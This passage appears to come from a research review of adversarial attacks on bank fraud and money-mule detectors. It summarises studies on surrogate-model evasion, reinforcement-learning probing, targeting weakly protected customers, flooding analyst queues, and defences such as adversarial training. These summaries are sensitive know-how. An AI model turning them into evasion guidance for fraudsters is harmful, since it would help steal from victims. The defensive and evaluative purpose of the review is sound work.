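Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested an attack on a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The attack cut the share of frauds caught by a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features, from 92% to 56%. They then tried 36 of the disguised frauds on a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and 34 got past it. However, the attack altered all 30 features at once, including 28 that the data's publisher had scrambled to protect customers, so nobody could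 say what real payment would produce such a record. The experiment shows that attacks can transfer between models, but not that a thief could carry them out.

A criminal's main difficulty is obtaining data to train the surrogate. Banks rarely release transaction data, and data with fraud labels is even rarer. Attackers in published studies often have more data than the term "black box" suggests.

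### Two tests with Italian researchers and a bank's own system

BankSealer was developed at Politecnico di Milano and used by a bank that worked with the researchers. It builds a profile of each customer's habits and ranks new payments by how far they depart from it. Carminati, Polino and colleagues attacked the system using data from one of the largest Italian banks (*Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, 2018). Their attacker understood how the system worked, could estimate its risk scores, and made each fraud resemble the victim's usual payments. The bank knew of no frauds in the data, so the researchers created them with help from bank staff.

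BankSealer still caught up to 80% of the disguised frauds, with a false-positive rate just under 10%. That rate would be hard to manage because the bank's analysts could check only about 1–5% of transactions.

In their 2020 study, Carminati and colleagues tested six detectors, including BankSealer, against attackers with four levels of knowledge. They used about a million real bank transfers and added synthetic frauds equal to about 1% of them. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers, roughly what the bank's staff could review. In the black-box attack, the attacker had transfers from 2012–13 to train a surrogate model, plus one month of each victim's history. The detectors had learned from later data and used different features. The attacker sent only the frauds that the surrogate accepted, which ruled out 30% to 50% of those planned.

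| Detector | Undisguised frauds missed | Frauds missed in the black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 6% | 80–87% |
| Hybrid trained with analysts' feedback | 10% | 54–84% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% |
| BankSealer | 89% | 75–95% |

The ranges cover three patterns of theft, and the middle column comes from a separate validation set. The four detectors that had worked well performed much worse under the attack. BankSealer's figures are weak evidence of the attack's effect, since it already missed 89% of undisguised frauds in this test. The researchers had kept the bank's settings, which mostly treated transfers from foreign countries as suspicious.

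Knowing more usually made surprisingly little difference until the attacker knew everything. In one pattern of theft, an attacker with the bank's training data got 57% of frauds past the random forest, compared with 63% without those data. Knowing how the bank computed its features did help against the hybrid detector, raising evasion to 90%. With full knowledge, every fraud the attacker sent got through, because an attacker with an exact copy of the detector can drop any fraud that the copy flags. The amount the attacker could still steal is more informative, and it reached about €23 million against the logistic regression.

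An evasion rate also counts transfers rather than victims. In one pattern, 63% of the fraudulent transfers got past the random forest, but it detected the attack on 93% of the victims because the attacker planned 20 transfers from each. The attacker stole about €650,000 in that pattern, compared with €2.3 million against the logistic regression. When a caller persuades a customer to send one large instant payment, the detector has only one chance to catch the fraud.

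### Whether the disguised fraud could exist

Cartella and colleagues at Sony first tried attack algorithms made for images, but none of the disguised cases succeeded because the algorithms used the wrong cut-off between acceptance and rejection. After they corrected the cut-off, all 82 cases that the detector had flagged got past it, but some algorithms produced records full of impossible values. With one algorithm, 87% of the values were unrealistic. The researchers then added rules that prevented impossible values and left certain fields unchanged, and the success rate stayed at 100%. They also steered the attack away from fields that reviewers were likely to check, which with one algorithm cut the number of changes to those fields from 592 to 214.

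These results come from 1,000 German loan applications, with rejected applications standing in for fraud. A loan applicant fills in much of the form, but a thief making a payment controls few of the features. Cartella and colleagues reported similar results on an online payment data set but gave no details.

They also tested an unidentified system in daily use. They trained a surrogate, used it to disguise 44 frauds, and submitted them. The live system lowered the risk score of 35 but automatically accepted only six, or 14%. The gap between 100% in the laboratory and 14% here has several possible causes, since the live test involved a different task and an unknown detector that they could attack only through a surrogate. The gap is still a reason not to treat laboratory success rates as forecasts. Six acceptances out of 44 could also be very profitable for a criminal, depending on how much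 is lost with each failure.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on when researchers enforce the rules. The researchers attacked a neural network with the same method in three ways. In the first, the attack ignored the rules and the researchers discarded impossible records afterwards. In the second, the attack corrected each record as it went. In the third, it also changed only the fields that a real attacker could control. The table gives the average number of possible records that fooled the model.

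| Data | Impossible records discarded afterwards | Rules built into the attack | Rules built in, and only controllable fields changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071 | 2,832 |
| IEEE-CIS online card payments | 0 | 94 | 4 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17 | 13 |

Discarding impossible records after an attack makes a detector look safe when the attack was just poorly designed. On the loan data, an attacker who followed the rules for valid records from the start succeeded hundreds of times more often. The count rose again in the last column because every altered record was then valid, up from 78%.

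Online payments showed the opposite result. When the attacker could change only realistic fields, successful attacks fell from 94 to 4. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the fields an attacker controls overlap with those the model relies on. Loan applicants control fields that matter a great deal to the model, while much of the useful information about online payments comes from features the institution computes itself. This result is more encouraging for payment systems than most headline evasion rates, although the loan and payment figures come from models of very different quality.

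### Learning from refusals

An attacker with no past payment data and no knowledge of the trained model can learn from which payments go through. FRAUD-RLA does this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each success, and gradually favours what has worked. For each new card, the program chooses the features it controls, and the detector accepts or refuses the payment.

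*FRAUD-RLA* tested its attack on simulated card payments, the real European card payments that Fok and colleagues also used, and artificial clusters of points. Each detector combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule against extreme values. The paper compared its attack with a simpler one that copied the general pattern of legitimate payments, using a sample of real data that FRAUD-RLA did not have.

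In the most realistic setting for the simulated payments, which hid the histories of both the card and the terminal, the random forest still stopped most frauds. Across 4,000 attempts, 28% of FRAUD-RLA's frauds got through, compared with 26% for the simpler attack and about 18% of undisguised frauds in the forest's ordinary test. Against the neural network, FRAUD-RLA succeeded 97% of the time and the simpler attack 33%. On the real payments, with a quarter of the features fixed and half hidden, 64% of FRAUD-RLA's frauds got past the forest and 96% got past the neural network. The publisher had scrambled those features, which removed their meaning, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control.

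A thief also loses cards while learning what a detector will accept. In the most realistic simulated setting, the forest refused 76% of the first 300 attempts, or about 228. Whether a thief could afford those losses depends on the price of a replacement card, just as the price of mule accounts decided whether a scheme was profitable in the theoretical examples. Attacks succeeded much sooner against the neural network, which let through about 80% of the first 300 attempts.

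The researchers do not consider FRAUD-RLA an immediate threat to real systems. It cannot yet handle categorical features such as merchant type, and it does not account for limits on how often a fraudster can try without raising an alarm. The researchers also balanced the data, which made fraud far more common than in reality. The program learns the outcome of each attempt immediately, whereas a reviewer may freeze a real payment hours or days later. A fraudster who has already moved the money may not care, but the delay makes it harder to tell which choice led to detection.

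Random forests were more robust than neural networks in both FRAUD-RLA and the 2020 Italian study, but tree-based models are not a safe choice in general. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tests on online payments, gradient-boosted trees were the least robust of three models when the attack could produce impossible records, and the most robust when the researchers discarded those records.

### Which customers a detector protects least

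A detector that compares each payment with the customer's habits should work best for people with steady habits and a long history. The 2018 BankSealer study supports this. In simulated attacks where malware diverted a customer's transfer to another Italian account, profiles of individual customers caught 45% of the frauds. The figure fell to 30% when the test included customers with few past transactions, and to 18% when a single model covered everyone.

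In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could work out which customers a detector protects least. They used about 3.2 million purchases from an online shopping platform from 2010 to 2012. A surrogate detector estimated how much a thief could steal from each monitored customer unnoticed, and a second model learned to predict this amount from the customer's spending. The researchers then planted frauds in the 100 accounts with the highest predicted losses and tested those frauds on a different detector, trained on other customers.

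Of the crude frauds in randomly chosen accounts, 24% went undetected. In accounts the method selected, that share rose to 38%, and the average amount stolen rose from €215 to €574. Disguising the frauds mattered more than selecting the accounts. Frauds the researchers altered to delay detection went undetected 93% of the time in randomly chosen accounts and up to 99% of the time in selected ones.

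The detectors were weak to begin with because the data had no fraud labels, so they could only flag unusual purchases. The study also excluded customers with fewer than 30 purchases, almost 99% of the total, including those whose habits would have been hardest for a detector to learn. It therefore shows that protection varies among regular customers but provides little evidence about new ones.

Doytshman and colleagues suggest that a platform calculate the same scores itself and give exposed customers extra identity checks or a lower threshold. They did not test either measure. A lower threshold would also cause more false alerts for these customers, so the detector could end up stopping honest payments most often for the people it protects least.

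### Which defences have held up

Adversarial training is the defence with the most support. It adds disguised frauds to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. Zeng and colleagues compared it with two other defences, using the attack that follows the rules and changes only controllable fields. One clips unusually high or low values before the model scores a record. The other is an ensemble, which averages the scores of a logistic regression, a neural network and gradient-boosted trees.

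The scores below summarise precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of cases that are fraudulent or, for the loans, the share that default.

| Data (prevalence) | Neural network, no attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping | Attack, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans (20%) | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
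| IEEE-CIS online card payments (3.5%) | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments (0.6%) | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training restored the loan model's original performance and helped less on the two payment data sets. Clipping had no effect or made performance worse. Under attack, the ensemble did about as badly as guessing on the online payments and worse than guessing on the loans. The ensemble had the best score on the real European card payments, but those include so few frauds that results varied widely between runs.

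The gains from adversarial training are probably a best case, because the researchers tested the model on the same kind of attack they had trained it on. In a 2023 review, Lunghi and colleagues point out that training against one kind of disguise typically does not protect against others, and that robustness tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. If a fraud network changed its method, it would face a model trained against the old one. An operator could keep adding new disguises to the training data as it finds them, but it would then enter the cycle of retraining and response that the theoretical models describe.

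Another approach is to build the detector around features that the attacker can neither change nor see. The *FRAUD-RLA* team were working on this in 2025 and had no results yet. Two existing findings suggest that it could help. Successful attacks on the online payments fell from 94 to 4, and the random forest resisted attacks when both histories were hidden. Such a detector would disadvantage people with little history, because these features contain hardly any information about them. It would also protect less against a network that buys accounts with a good record.

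### What carries over to a national payment system

These studies attacked detectors for one bank's transfers, one shop's purchases or anonymous card payments, not models run by a central bank or payment operator. All the tests were offline except for Cartella and colleagues' 44 frauds. Much of the data dates from 2010–2015, before many countries had instant payments. The exact evasion rates are therefore poor predictions for UPI or Pix, where some relevant conditions differ in ways that could help either fraudsters or detectors.

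Foreign payees made fraud easier to spot in the BankSealer tests. Individual profiles caught 81% of diverted transfers when the money went abroad, but only 45% when it stayed in Italy. Most payees on a national payment rail are domestic, so a detector there usually lacks one of the clearest signs of fraud.

Not knowing the customer's history is also less of an obstacle for the thief where the model scores mule accounts, as India's does. A network that controls an account knows its full transaction history and can shape that history from the day the account opens. The network could also use freezes on its accounts as a small set of labelled data. But a national system can draw on information that the network does not have, such as complaints made to other banks.

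The researchers had to hope that frauds that fooled their surrogate would also fool a different detector. A network facing a model shared by many banks could do without a surrogate, because it could test the model itself at any of those banks. This advantage would shrink if each bank added its own data.

Detectors that use the links between accounts pose a different problem for an attacker. The models in these studies all score a payment, a customer's sequence of purchases or a loan application, and none follows money from account to account as Brazil's tracing algorithm does. A fraud network could add misleading links among its own mules, but each link would take accounts, time and money that the network could otherwise use to move stolen funds. It has much less control over links to victims, because their payments have to arrive in some account.

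## Tests on simulated and released payment data

Most of the attacks on detectors used old records from a single bank or shop. Other researchers have tested detectors on hundreds of millions of transactions, but the fraudsters in those tests don't adapt to the detectors. Much of this work uses simulated data because labelled payment records are hard to get. Researchers know exactly which simulated accounts are illicit because they created them. Real records capture genuine behaviour, but their labels cover only the mules that a bank caught.

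### A simulated year of British payments

The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, ran *Project Hertha* (2025) jointly with the Bank of England. The experiment tested whether the operator of a payment system could help banks find accounts used to launder money, even though the operator knows little about the people making payments. Unlike a single bank, the operator sees payments between all banks.

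The team trained a generative model on anonymised bank records and used it to produce a year of transactions for artificial customers whose income and spending matched British statistics. The data contain 308 million transactions across 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. The team then added 2,000 laundering schemes, which followed ten patterns taken from published reports and expert advice. In one pattern, many accounts pay into a single account, which then pays many others. In another, the money passes through other accounts and returns to the first. The schemes can represent the proceeds of fraud or of other crimes.

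Each simulated bank saw everything its own customers did across all payment methods. The operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the payer and payee. The models trained on data from the first nine months, with labels for seven of the ten patterns. The team tested them on the last three months, when each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. The table shows the share of illicit accounts that boosted trees found.

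| Patterns | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with labels | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Three withheld | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All ten | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Banks that used the operator's scores found 12% more illicit accounts than banks working alone, a gain of five percentage points in recall. Since about 1% of accounts were illicit, a model that flags 1% of accounts has roughly equal precision and recall. About half of the flagged customers were therefore honest, even with the shared scores.

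In the earlier Project Aurora, the hub reported a much larger gain from pooling data, a threefold improvement. But the banks in Aurora's comparison worked separately and used fixed rules, whereas Hertha's banks already used the same machine-learning method as the operator. Much of what a national system appears to add may therefore depend on how good the banks' own models are.

Banks did worse when they relied on the operator's score alone than when they used their own models. They did best when they added the score to their own model as a feature, so that the model could learn when the score was reliable. Adding the score helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at several banks, and it doubled detection accuracy for some of them. The operator was much worse at detecting schemes that used few accounts and mixed transfers with cash.

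### How far withheld patterns stand in for adaptation

The fall from 52% to 33% for banks is the result most relevant to adaptation, because the three withheld patterns represent methods that fraud networks might invent after a bank has trained its model.

The withheld patterns are only mildly novel, because the team built them from familiar parts. One has the same network shape as a pattern in the training labels, and its warning signs (new accounts, abrupt changes in behaviour and rapid movement of money) all appear among the seven labelled patterns. This may be why the banks' model still found a third of the accounts. A fraud network that had learned which signs the detector uses would try to avoid them.

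The simulated criminals also do not react to the detector. None of them slows down, splits payments or moves to another bank after an account freeze. The experiment measures what happens when a pattern is missing from the labels. Real adaptation could do less damage if a network only adjusted its amounts slightly, or far more because a network would keep the changes that worked.

In the team's tests, Isolation Forest was worse than the boosted trees at finding new fraud methods. It is an unsupervised model, so it needs no labels, and it gives high scores to accounts that differ from the rest. On the operator's data it found 5% of the accounts in the withheld patterns, while the boosted trees found 31%. Across all ten patterns it found 6%, compared with 39%. Between 92% and 95% of its flags were wrong, because unusual accounts are mostly honest ones, such as those of people who have just sold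 a house or received an inheritance.

A deep-learning model that reads sequences of transactions raised the operator's average precision, a summary score out of 1, from 0.10 to 0.23 on the withheld patterns and from 0.43 to 0.47 on the labelled ones. The model still needed labels, and it scored about half as high on the withheld patterns as on the labelled ones.

As more accounts are flagged, the share that are illicit also falls quickly. The 500 riskiest accounts made up 0.2% of those the operator scored, which implies about 250,000 accounts, of which about 2,500 were illicit. Of the first 500 flags, 95% were correct. Based on the published percentages, the next 2,000 flags would have added about 500 illicit accounts, or one for every four flags, and the 2,200 after those would have added about 300, or one for every seven.

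### The feedback loop

The BIS Innovation Hub concluded that a model like this needs a steady supply of confirmed cases, and it set out a loop of six steps:

1. The operator's model identifies suspicious accounts in payment data.
2. The operator sends the scores to the banks concerned.
3. Each bank compares the score with what it knows about the customer and decides whether to investigate.
4. The bank's analysts investigate.
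5. The bank tells the operator the outcome.
6. The operator retrains its model on these outcomes.

The loop labels only accounts that somebody flagged, so if the operator and the bank both give a new fraud method a low score, retraining could lower its score further. Random checks on some low-scoring accounts would help, but they would take staff time and intrude on honest customers.

A fraud network may also get feedback and adapt faster than the operator. It learns that a bank has frozen its account when the next withdrawal fails, while the operator has to wait for an investigation, a report and the next retraining. The experiment did not simulate these delays.

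A new system also needs initial labels, and the hub's suggested sources include past fraud reports from banks, police intelligence, simulated data and unsupervised models. The poor results of Isolation Forest count against starting with an unsupervised model, because most of the people banks investigated early on would be honest.

### Indian accounts and a cut-off date for each

The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, which developed MuleHunter.ai, has released about 400 million Indian retail banking transactions from July 2020 to July 2025. The data include 96,091 labelled accounts, of which 2,683 are confirmed mules. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) trains a separate detector on these data and does not test MuleHunter.ai.

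The model scores each account by combining information from its transactions with information from nearby points in a network. The points are accounts, customers, transactions, payees, addresses, postal codes and branches, and related points are connected. Accounts that share an address or pay the same payee are therefore close together.

A confirmed mule's records also contain traces of the investigation, such as the date of a freeze. A model with access to these would just learn what the bank already knew. Ahmad and Deodhar removed such fields and ended each mule's data the day before investigators flagged the account. For all other accounts, the data ended the day before the last transaction. This left 94,063 usable accounts, 2.6% of them mules.

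The test set contained 14,110 accounts that were not in the network model's training data, including 373 mules. The model found 337 of the mules and wrongly flagged 68 of the 13,737 other accounts, for a recall of 90%, a precision of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A boosted-tree model given the same histories but no links between accounts found 222 mules and wrongly flagged 58 accounts. The links probably account for much of the difference, although the network model's results also depended heavily on how many neighbouring records it could read.

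### Why the test says little about later methods

Ahmad and Deodhar divided the accounts at random, with 70% for training, 15% for choosing a threshold and 15% for the test. The test therefore measures how well the model detects mules among accounts outside its training data, but not how well a model trained on one year's data would detect the next year's mules.

Suppose that in 2024 fraud networks stopped forwarding money within minutes and began leaving it in accounts overnight. The training and test accounts would both include mules from 2022 and 2025, so the model would already have learned both methods before it was tested. The cut-off dates do not prevent this because they hide only an account's own later history. The model can still learn from other accounts that investigators flagged later.

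To test the model against later methods, researchers would train it only on accounts flagged by, for example, the end of 2023 and test it on mules flagged afterwards. The random division may also have put members of the same mule ring in both the training and test groups, which would make some test accounts easier to recognise.

The cut-off for honest accounts may have helped the model too. An honest account's history always ends just before a transaction, while a mule may have had no transactions for weeks before investigators flagged it. The model receives the age of every transaction relative to the cut-off, so it could use this difference. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that a pattern in how they set the dates could be visible to the model. They recommend choosing the date by some event that does not depend on the account's activity.

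The test also doesn't show how early the model would have caught each mule, because the model was given the mule's history up to the day before investigators reached their conclusion. On an instant payment system, the stolen money would usually have left the account long before then.

The data also label any mule that the banks missed as an honest account, so the model learns to treat its behaviour as normal. Some of the 68 false alarms may therefore have been real mules. If a fraud network had already found a way past the banks' existing checks, the model would have learned to let it through too.

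### The same detector at a lower prevalence

The sample contains one mule for every 38 accounts, far more than a bank would expect among all its customers. Precision depends heavily on this proportion (see the formula in the first section). The table below holds recall at 90% and the false-positive rate at 0.5% for one million accounts, and varies only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Mules | Mules flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
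|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6%, as in the Indian sample | 26,000 | 23,400 | 4,870 | 83% |
| 1%, as in Project Hertha | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.0035% | 35 | 32 | 5,000 | 0.6% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision falls to about 15%, so roughly five out of six flagged customers are honest.

The 0.1% figure is an assumption, because nobody knows how many mules go undetected, and the true figure may be lower. *Financial Mule Detection*, Ashoka University's description of a project with a large private Indian lender, puts true positives at under 0.0035%. It does not specify whether this is a share of accounts, so the last row of the table is only a rough lower case.

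The model could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 honest accounts if half of its flags were to be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%. At a prevalence of 0.0035%, the limit would be about one in 32,000. The test included only 13,737 honest accounts, too few to show whether any model meets the stricter limit.

The calculation assumes that the honest accounts in the sample are like a bank's ordinary customers. The false-positive rate among ordinary customers could be well below 0.5% if the sample includes many accounts that had already looked suspicious, or above 0.5% if it leaves out unusual but honest accounts.

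Adaptation would lower precision as well as recall. Suppose that fraud networks learned to evade the model and its recall fell from 90% to 45%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would flag 450 mules and the same 4,995 honest accounts, and its precision would fall from 15% to 8%. The bank would review almost as many accounts and inconvenience as many honest customers, but catch half as many mules.

### How many alerts a team can review

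Staffing often limits how many of a model's alerts a bank can use. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a mule detector at OCBC, the Singaporean bank where they work. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and three full-time analysts can investigate about 100 of them. In December 2025, the analysts confirmed 89% of the cases they reviewed as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's earlier rules.

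That result covers only the cases ranked highest for review. In tests on past data, the model found 82% of the mules among the cases that analysts had reviewed. Nobody knows how many mules were among the thousands of cases the team did not open each week. A network whose accounts ranked 500th would face little risk of review, even if the model scored them as suspicious.

At that pace, the OCBC team would need more than a year to work through the 5,895 alerts in the 0.1% row above. A bank with so few analysts would raise its threshold, flagging fewer honest customers but letting more mules through.

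The best model may also differ between small and large teams. In the Indian data, 99 of the 100 accounts that one boosted-tree model ranked highest were mules, compared with 92 for the model that used links. But the top 500 accounts included 91% of all the mules for the model with links and 75% for the boosted-tree model. Ahmad and Deodhar suggest that a team limited to about 100 alerts a day would do better with the boosted-tree model.

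They also found that a model that ranks accounts well can still perform poorly once a bank fixes a threshold. A second model that used links ranked accounts better overall than their own model, but caught only 295 mules at the threshold they had chosen on separate accounts. That threshold lay at the extreme end of the second model's scores, where a small shift between two random groups of accounts made it miss many mules. Changing fraud methods could cause a larger shift.

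### A poorer setting: mobile money in Rwanda

Investigators have less information in Rwanda, where many people pay from mobile wallets run by the phone companies MTN and Airtel. Providers cannot currently link accounts across the two companies in enough detail, and confirmed cases are scarce and arrive late. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, designed a monitoring system for these conditions. They had no Rwandan transactions, so they tested it on SAML-D, a public set of 9.5 million simulated payments. About 0.1% of these payments are laundering, and they follow 17 patterns.

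The models were trained on the earliest payments and tested on the latest 1.4 million, about 1,700 of which were laundering payments. The tests compared boosted trees with fixed rules that flagged very large payments and payments between banks in different countries.

| | Fixed rules | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 152,464 | 72 |
| Correct alerts | 525 | 64 |
| Precision | 0.3% | 89% |
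| Laundering payments found | 31% | 4% |

The rules generated a huge number of alerts for investigators, while the trees generated very few and missed 96% of the laundering. Nahimana and Gaba deliberately set the trees' threshold high so that a small team would get cases that were likely to be real. They expect tips, audits and shared intelligence to uncover some of the laundering that the trees miss.

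They also estimated the workload, assuming 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours a day per analyst. For an illustrative five million payments a day, the trees would produce about 255 alerts and require 14 analysts. The rules would produce 533,000 alerts, which no team could review. To catch 34% of laundering payments with the trees, analysts would have to check the riskiest 5% of all payments, or 250,000 a day.

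About 63% of the fraudulent payments the trees missed were for 1,000 to 10,000 currency units. Payments of this size look like ordinary purchases and money sent to relatives. Nahimana and Gaba suggest adding links between accounts to find them, which also improved recall in the Indian data. In Rwanda, though, the providers would first have to connect their records, which raises legal and technical problems.

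The trees performed about equally well in the first, second and last third of the test period. This is weak evidence about adaptation, because the simulated launderers never change their patterns and the simulation covers only about ten months. The data also lack many distinctive features of mobile money, including SIM cards, agents who exchange cash for wallet balances, and accounts with different levels of identity checks. The study is useful for comparing alert workloads at a realistic prevalence of laundering, but its detection rates are not estimates for Rwanda.

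### Irreversible payments and limited time

An analyst can take days to check an account, but a suspicious Pix payment goes through once the 30- or 60-minute hold runs out. Zeimarani and colleagues built PixSim to study decisions under this limit. A rule lets each payment through, holds it for an analyst or refuses it.

A full run of the simulation covers about 1.08 million accounts and 36 million payments over 30 days, with fraud set at the 2025 rate of accepted complaints. Four parameters were adjusted to match that year's published figures, and the model was then left unchanged. In full-scale runs, the recovery procedure returned 9.6% of the disputed money, compared with an actual 9.0%.

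In the simulation, as in the real system, most of the stolen money leaves the first mule account before anyone can block it. When the simulated banks stopped no payments themselves, victims permanently lost 78.5% of the stolen money. The table shows their losses under three other rules, with a full team of six analysts and with only three.

| Rule | Six analysts | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 78.5% | 78.5% |
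| Hold the riskiest payments, up to an hourly limit | 41% | 53% |
| Hold risky payments and refuse the riskiest outright | 12% | 32% |
| Hold risky payments, but raise the threshold as the queue grows | 22% | 31% |

With six analysts, refusing the riskiest payments outright worked best because it used no staff time on the clearest cases. It lost its advantage with three analysts, when about 77% of its alerts expired before review, compared with 12% for the rule that adjusts to the queue. With four analysts, the adjusting rule at first seemed better, but ten further runs did not confirm this.

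A fraud network could exploit a long queue by sending its payments at busy times, or by creating harmless but suspicious-looking payments to keep analysts occupied. PixSim does not simulate either tactic. When Zeimarani and colleagues raised the fraud rate to five times its original level without adding staff, losses under the rules that held payments rose to between 37% and 59%. This gives some idea of how a sudden wave of fraud could affect a team of fixed size.

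In the simulation with six analysts, the rule that refuses the riskiest payments turned away about 404 honest payments in 20 days, about 361 of them because of analysts' mistakes. This result depends on the assumption that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the honest payments they review. The simulation also assumes a median review time of six minutes. By comparison, OCBC's analysts would spend more than an hour on each account if they did nothing else.

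### How much depends on the quality of the score

The 12% loss is probably too optimistic. PixSim's scorer has an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.95 on payments it had not seen. The AUC is the probability that a random fraudulent payment gets a higher score than a random legitimate one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. There are no public figures on how good the real scorers of Pix providers are.

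Zeimarani and colleagues therefore added noise to the scores. At an AUC of 0.82, victims still lost 57% of the stolen money under the rule that refuses the riskiest payments, about a quarter less than with no controls. At an AUC of 0.70, so many payments reached the maximum score that the rule refused 423,000 honest ones. The combined cost of fraud and wrongful refusals was almost eight times the amount victims had at stake, so letting every payment through would have been better.

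The scorer was unusually strong because of one feature, the number of payments that the receiving account had settled in the past year. This feature alone separated victims' payments from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.986, because simulated mule accounts do little except receive and forward stolen money. When the researchers removed the directory's payment counts, the same rule stopped 30% of victims' money before settlement instead of 57%. A fraud network might weaken a real detector in a similar way by using accounts with a busy history.

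Zeimarani and colleagues tried making mules more realistic by recruiting them from ordinary accounts. The mules became harder to spot, and the AUC of starting balance as a predictor fell from 0.97 to 0.68. But the simulated recovery procedure returned 79% of the money, because the accounts that banks blocked also held the mules' own savings. The researchers suggest that real mule accounts may be active but almost empty. They have not confirmed this, and they advise against using PixSim to test systems that look for mules.

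PixSim can also change its simulated fraud over time. In one test, the mix of scams, the amounts and the speed of forwarding shifted over 90 days, and the two rules the researchers compared refused 5% to 14% more honest payments a day than before. But the researchers set these changes in advance, so they happen whatever the detector does. A ring replaces the mules it loses but does not change its methods in response to the detector.

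### The months that PixSim could not reproduce

Brazil changed its rules for recovering money in early 2026, which let Zeimarani and colleagues test the simulator outside the period it was fitted to. They switched on the new rules for February to April and changed nothing else. Simulated recovery rose from 9.6% to 11.4%, but the published figure was 14.2%. Cases in which victims got all their money back made up 6.7% of the total value in the simulation, compared with 10.1% in reality.

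None of the documented rule changes explained the gap, whether tested separately or together. Faster complaints raised the recovery rate to the real figure only at an extreme setting, which also doubled the share of money that banks returned through their own precautionary freezes. In reality, that share had hardly changed. Immediate blocking raised recovery without producing more full refunds.

The simulated fraud population stays the same, but the real cases became fewer and larger over those months, and the published figures don't show why. The researchers reported the mismatch and left the parameters alone, because adjusting them could have produced the right total for the wrong reason.

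The failure also limits what PixSim can predict about tracing money beyond the first account, a practice that began in May 2026. PixSim projects that tracing would raise recovery to about 24%, based on assumptions about how many accounts the money passes through and how far the central bank traces it. It also assumes that fraud networks keep moving money as they did before tracing began.

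## Measurements of drift in real payment data

Real payment records include changes that a simulation leaves out, such as Christmas shopping, new payment apps and new scams. To find out how much these changes harm a fraud detector, researchers train it on data from one period and test it on data from later ones. Few have done this with instant payments or mule accounts, and most of the detailed evidence comes from card payments.

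### Testing a model on later payments

Researchers might train a model on payments from January to March, fix its settings, and then score payments from April to June. They may not use any data from the later months to build the model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a study of fraud models, uses only data from the first period, even to choose features and fill in missing values. The researchers then track how many frauds appear among a fixed number of alerts, because a bank's staff can check only a limited number.

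Suppose a team checks 100 cards a day. In April, fraudsters use 50 cards a day and the team finds 40 of them, so recall is 80% and precision is 40%. In June, fraudsters use 200 cards a day and the team finds 70, so precision rises to 70% and recall falls to 35%. But even a perfect model could have found only 100 of the 200. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) therefore divides the number of fraudulent cards found by the largest number the team could have found. This gives 80% in April and 70% in June, a much smaller decline than in recall.

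Customers, the amount of fraud and fraud methods can all change, and each leaves a different trace if the model and its threshold stay the same:

| What changes | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customers begin to pay in ways that look suspicious | Same | Rises | Falls |
| Fraudsters make more attempts with the same methods | Same | Same | Rises |
| Fraudsters adopt methods that the model scores lower | Falls | Same | Falls |

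These traces are harder to tell apart when the number of alerts is fixed. If honest customers' new habits fill the queue with false alerts, they crowd out frauds, and recall falls even though the fraudsters have changed nothing. Several changes can also happen at once. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of fraudsters devising new strategies while legitimate buyers take up mobile wallets.

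Changes in the features alone may not harm a fraud model's performance. *When to Retrain* (2026) compared the first and second halves of IEEE-CIS, a set of about 590,000 real online card payments. The values of 190 of its 428 features had shifted, but fraud models did not get consistently worse. In a data set this large, a statistical test can detect shifts too small to matter.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* therefore also tests whether the relation between features and fraud has changed. It measures how well a classifier can tell payments of the first period from later ones, once using the features alone and once with the fraud labels added. If the labels make the periods easier to tell apart, the relation has probably changed.

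### European card payments, 2013–2015

The 2017 study covers more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. In the system it describes, a model scores payments that have already gone through. Investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards, and the model receives their findings within a day. All other labels arrive late, either when customers read their statements and dispute a payment, or after a set period, when the system treats every undisputed payment as genuine.

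Investigators check only a small number of recent payments, all of which the model already suspected. The late labels cover all payments, but from an earlier period. In an earlier paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), the same team, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, assumed that investigators checked 100 payments a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. One week's findings came to 700 payments, while the 16 days of late labels covered about 2.6 million, so the 700 would have little effect on a single model trained on both.

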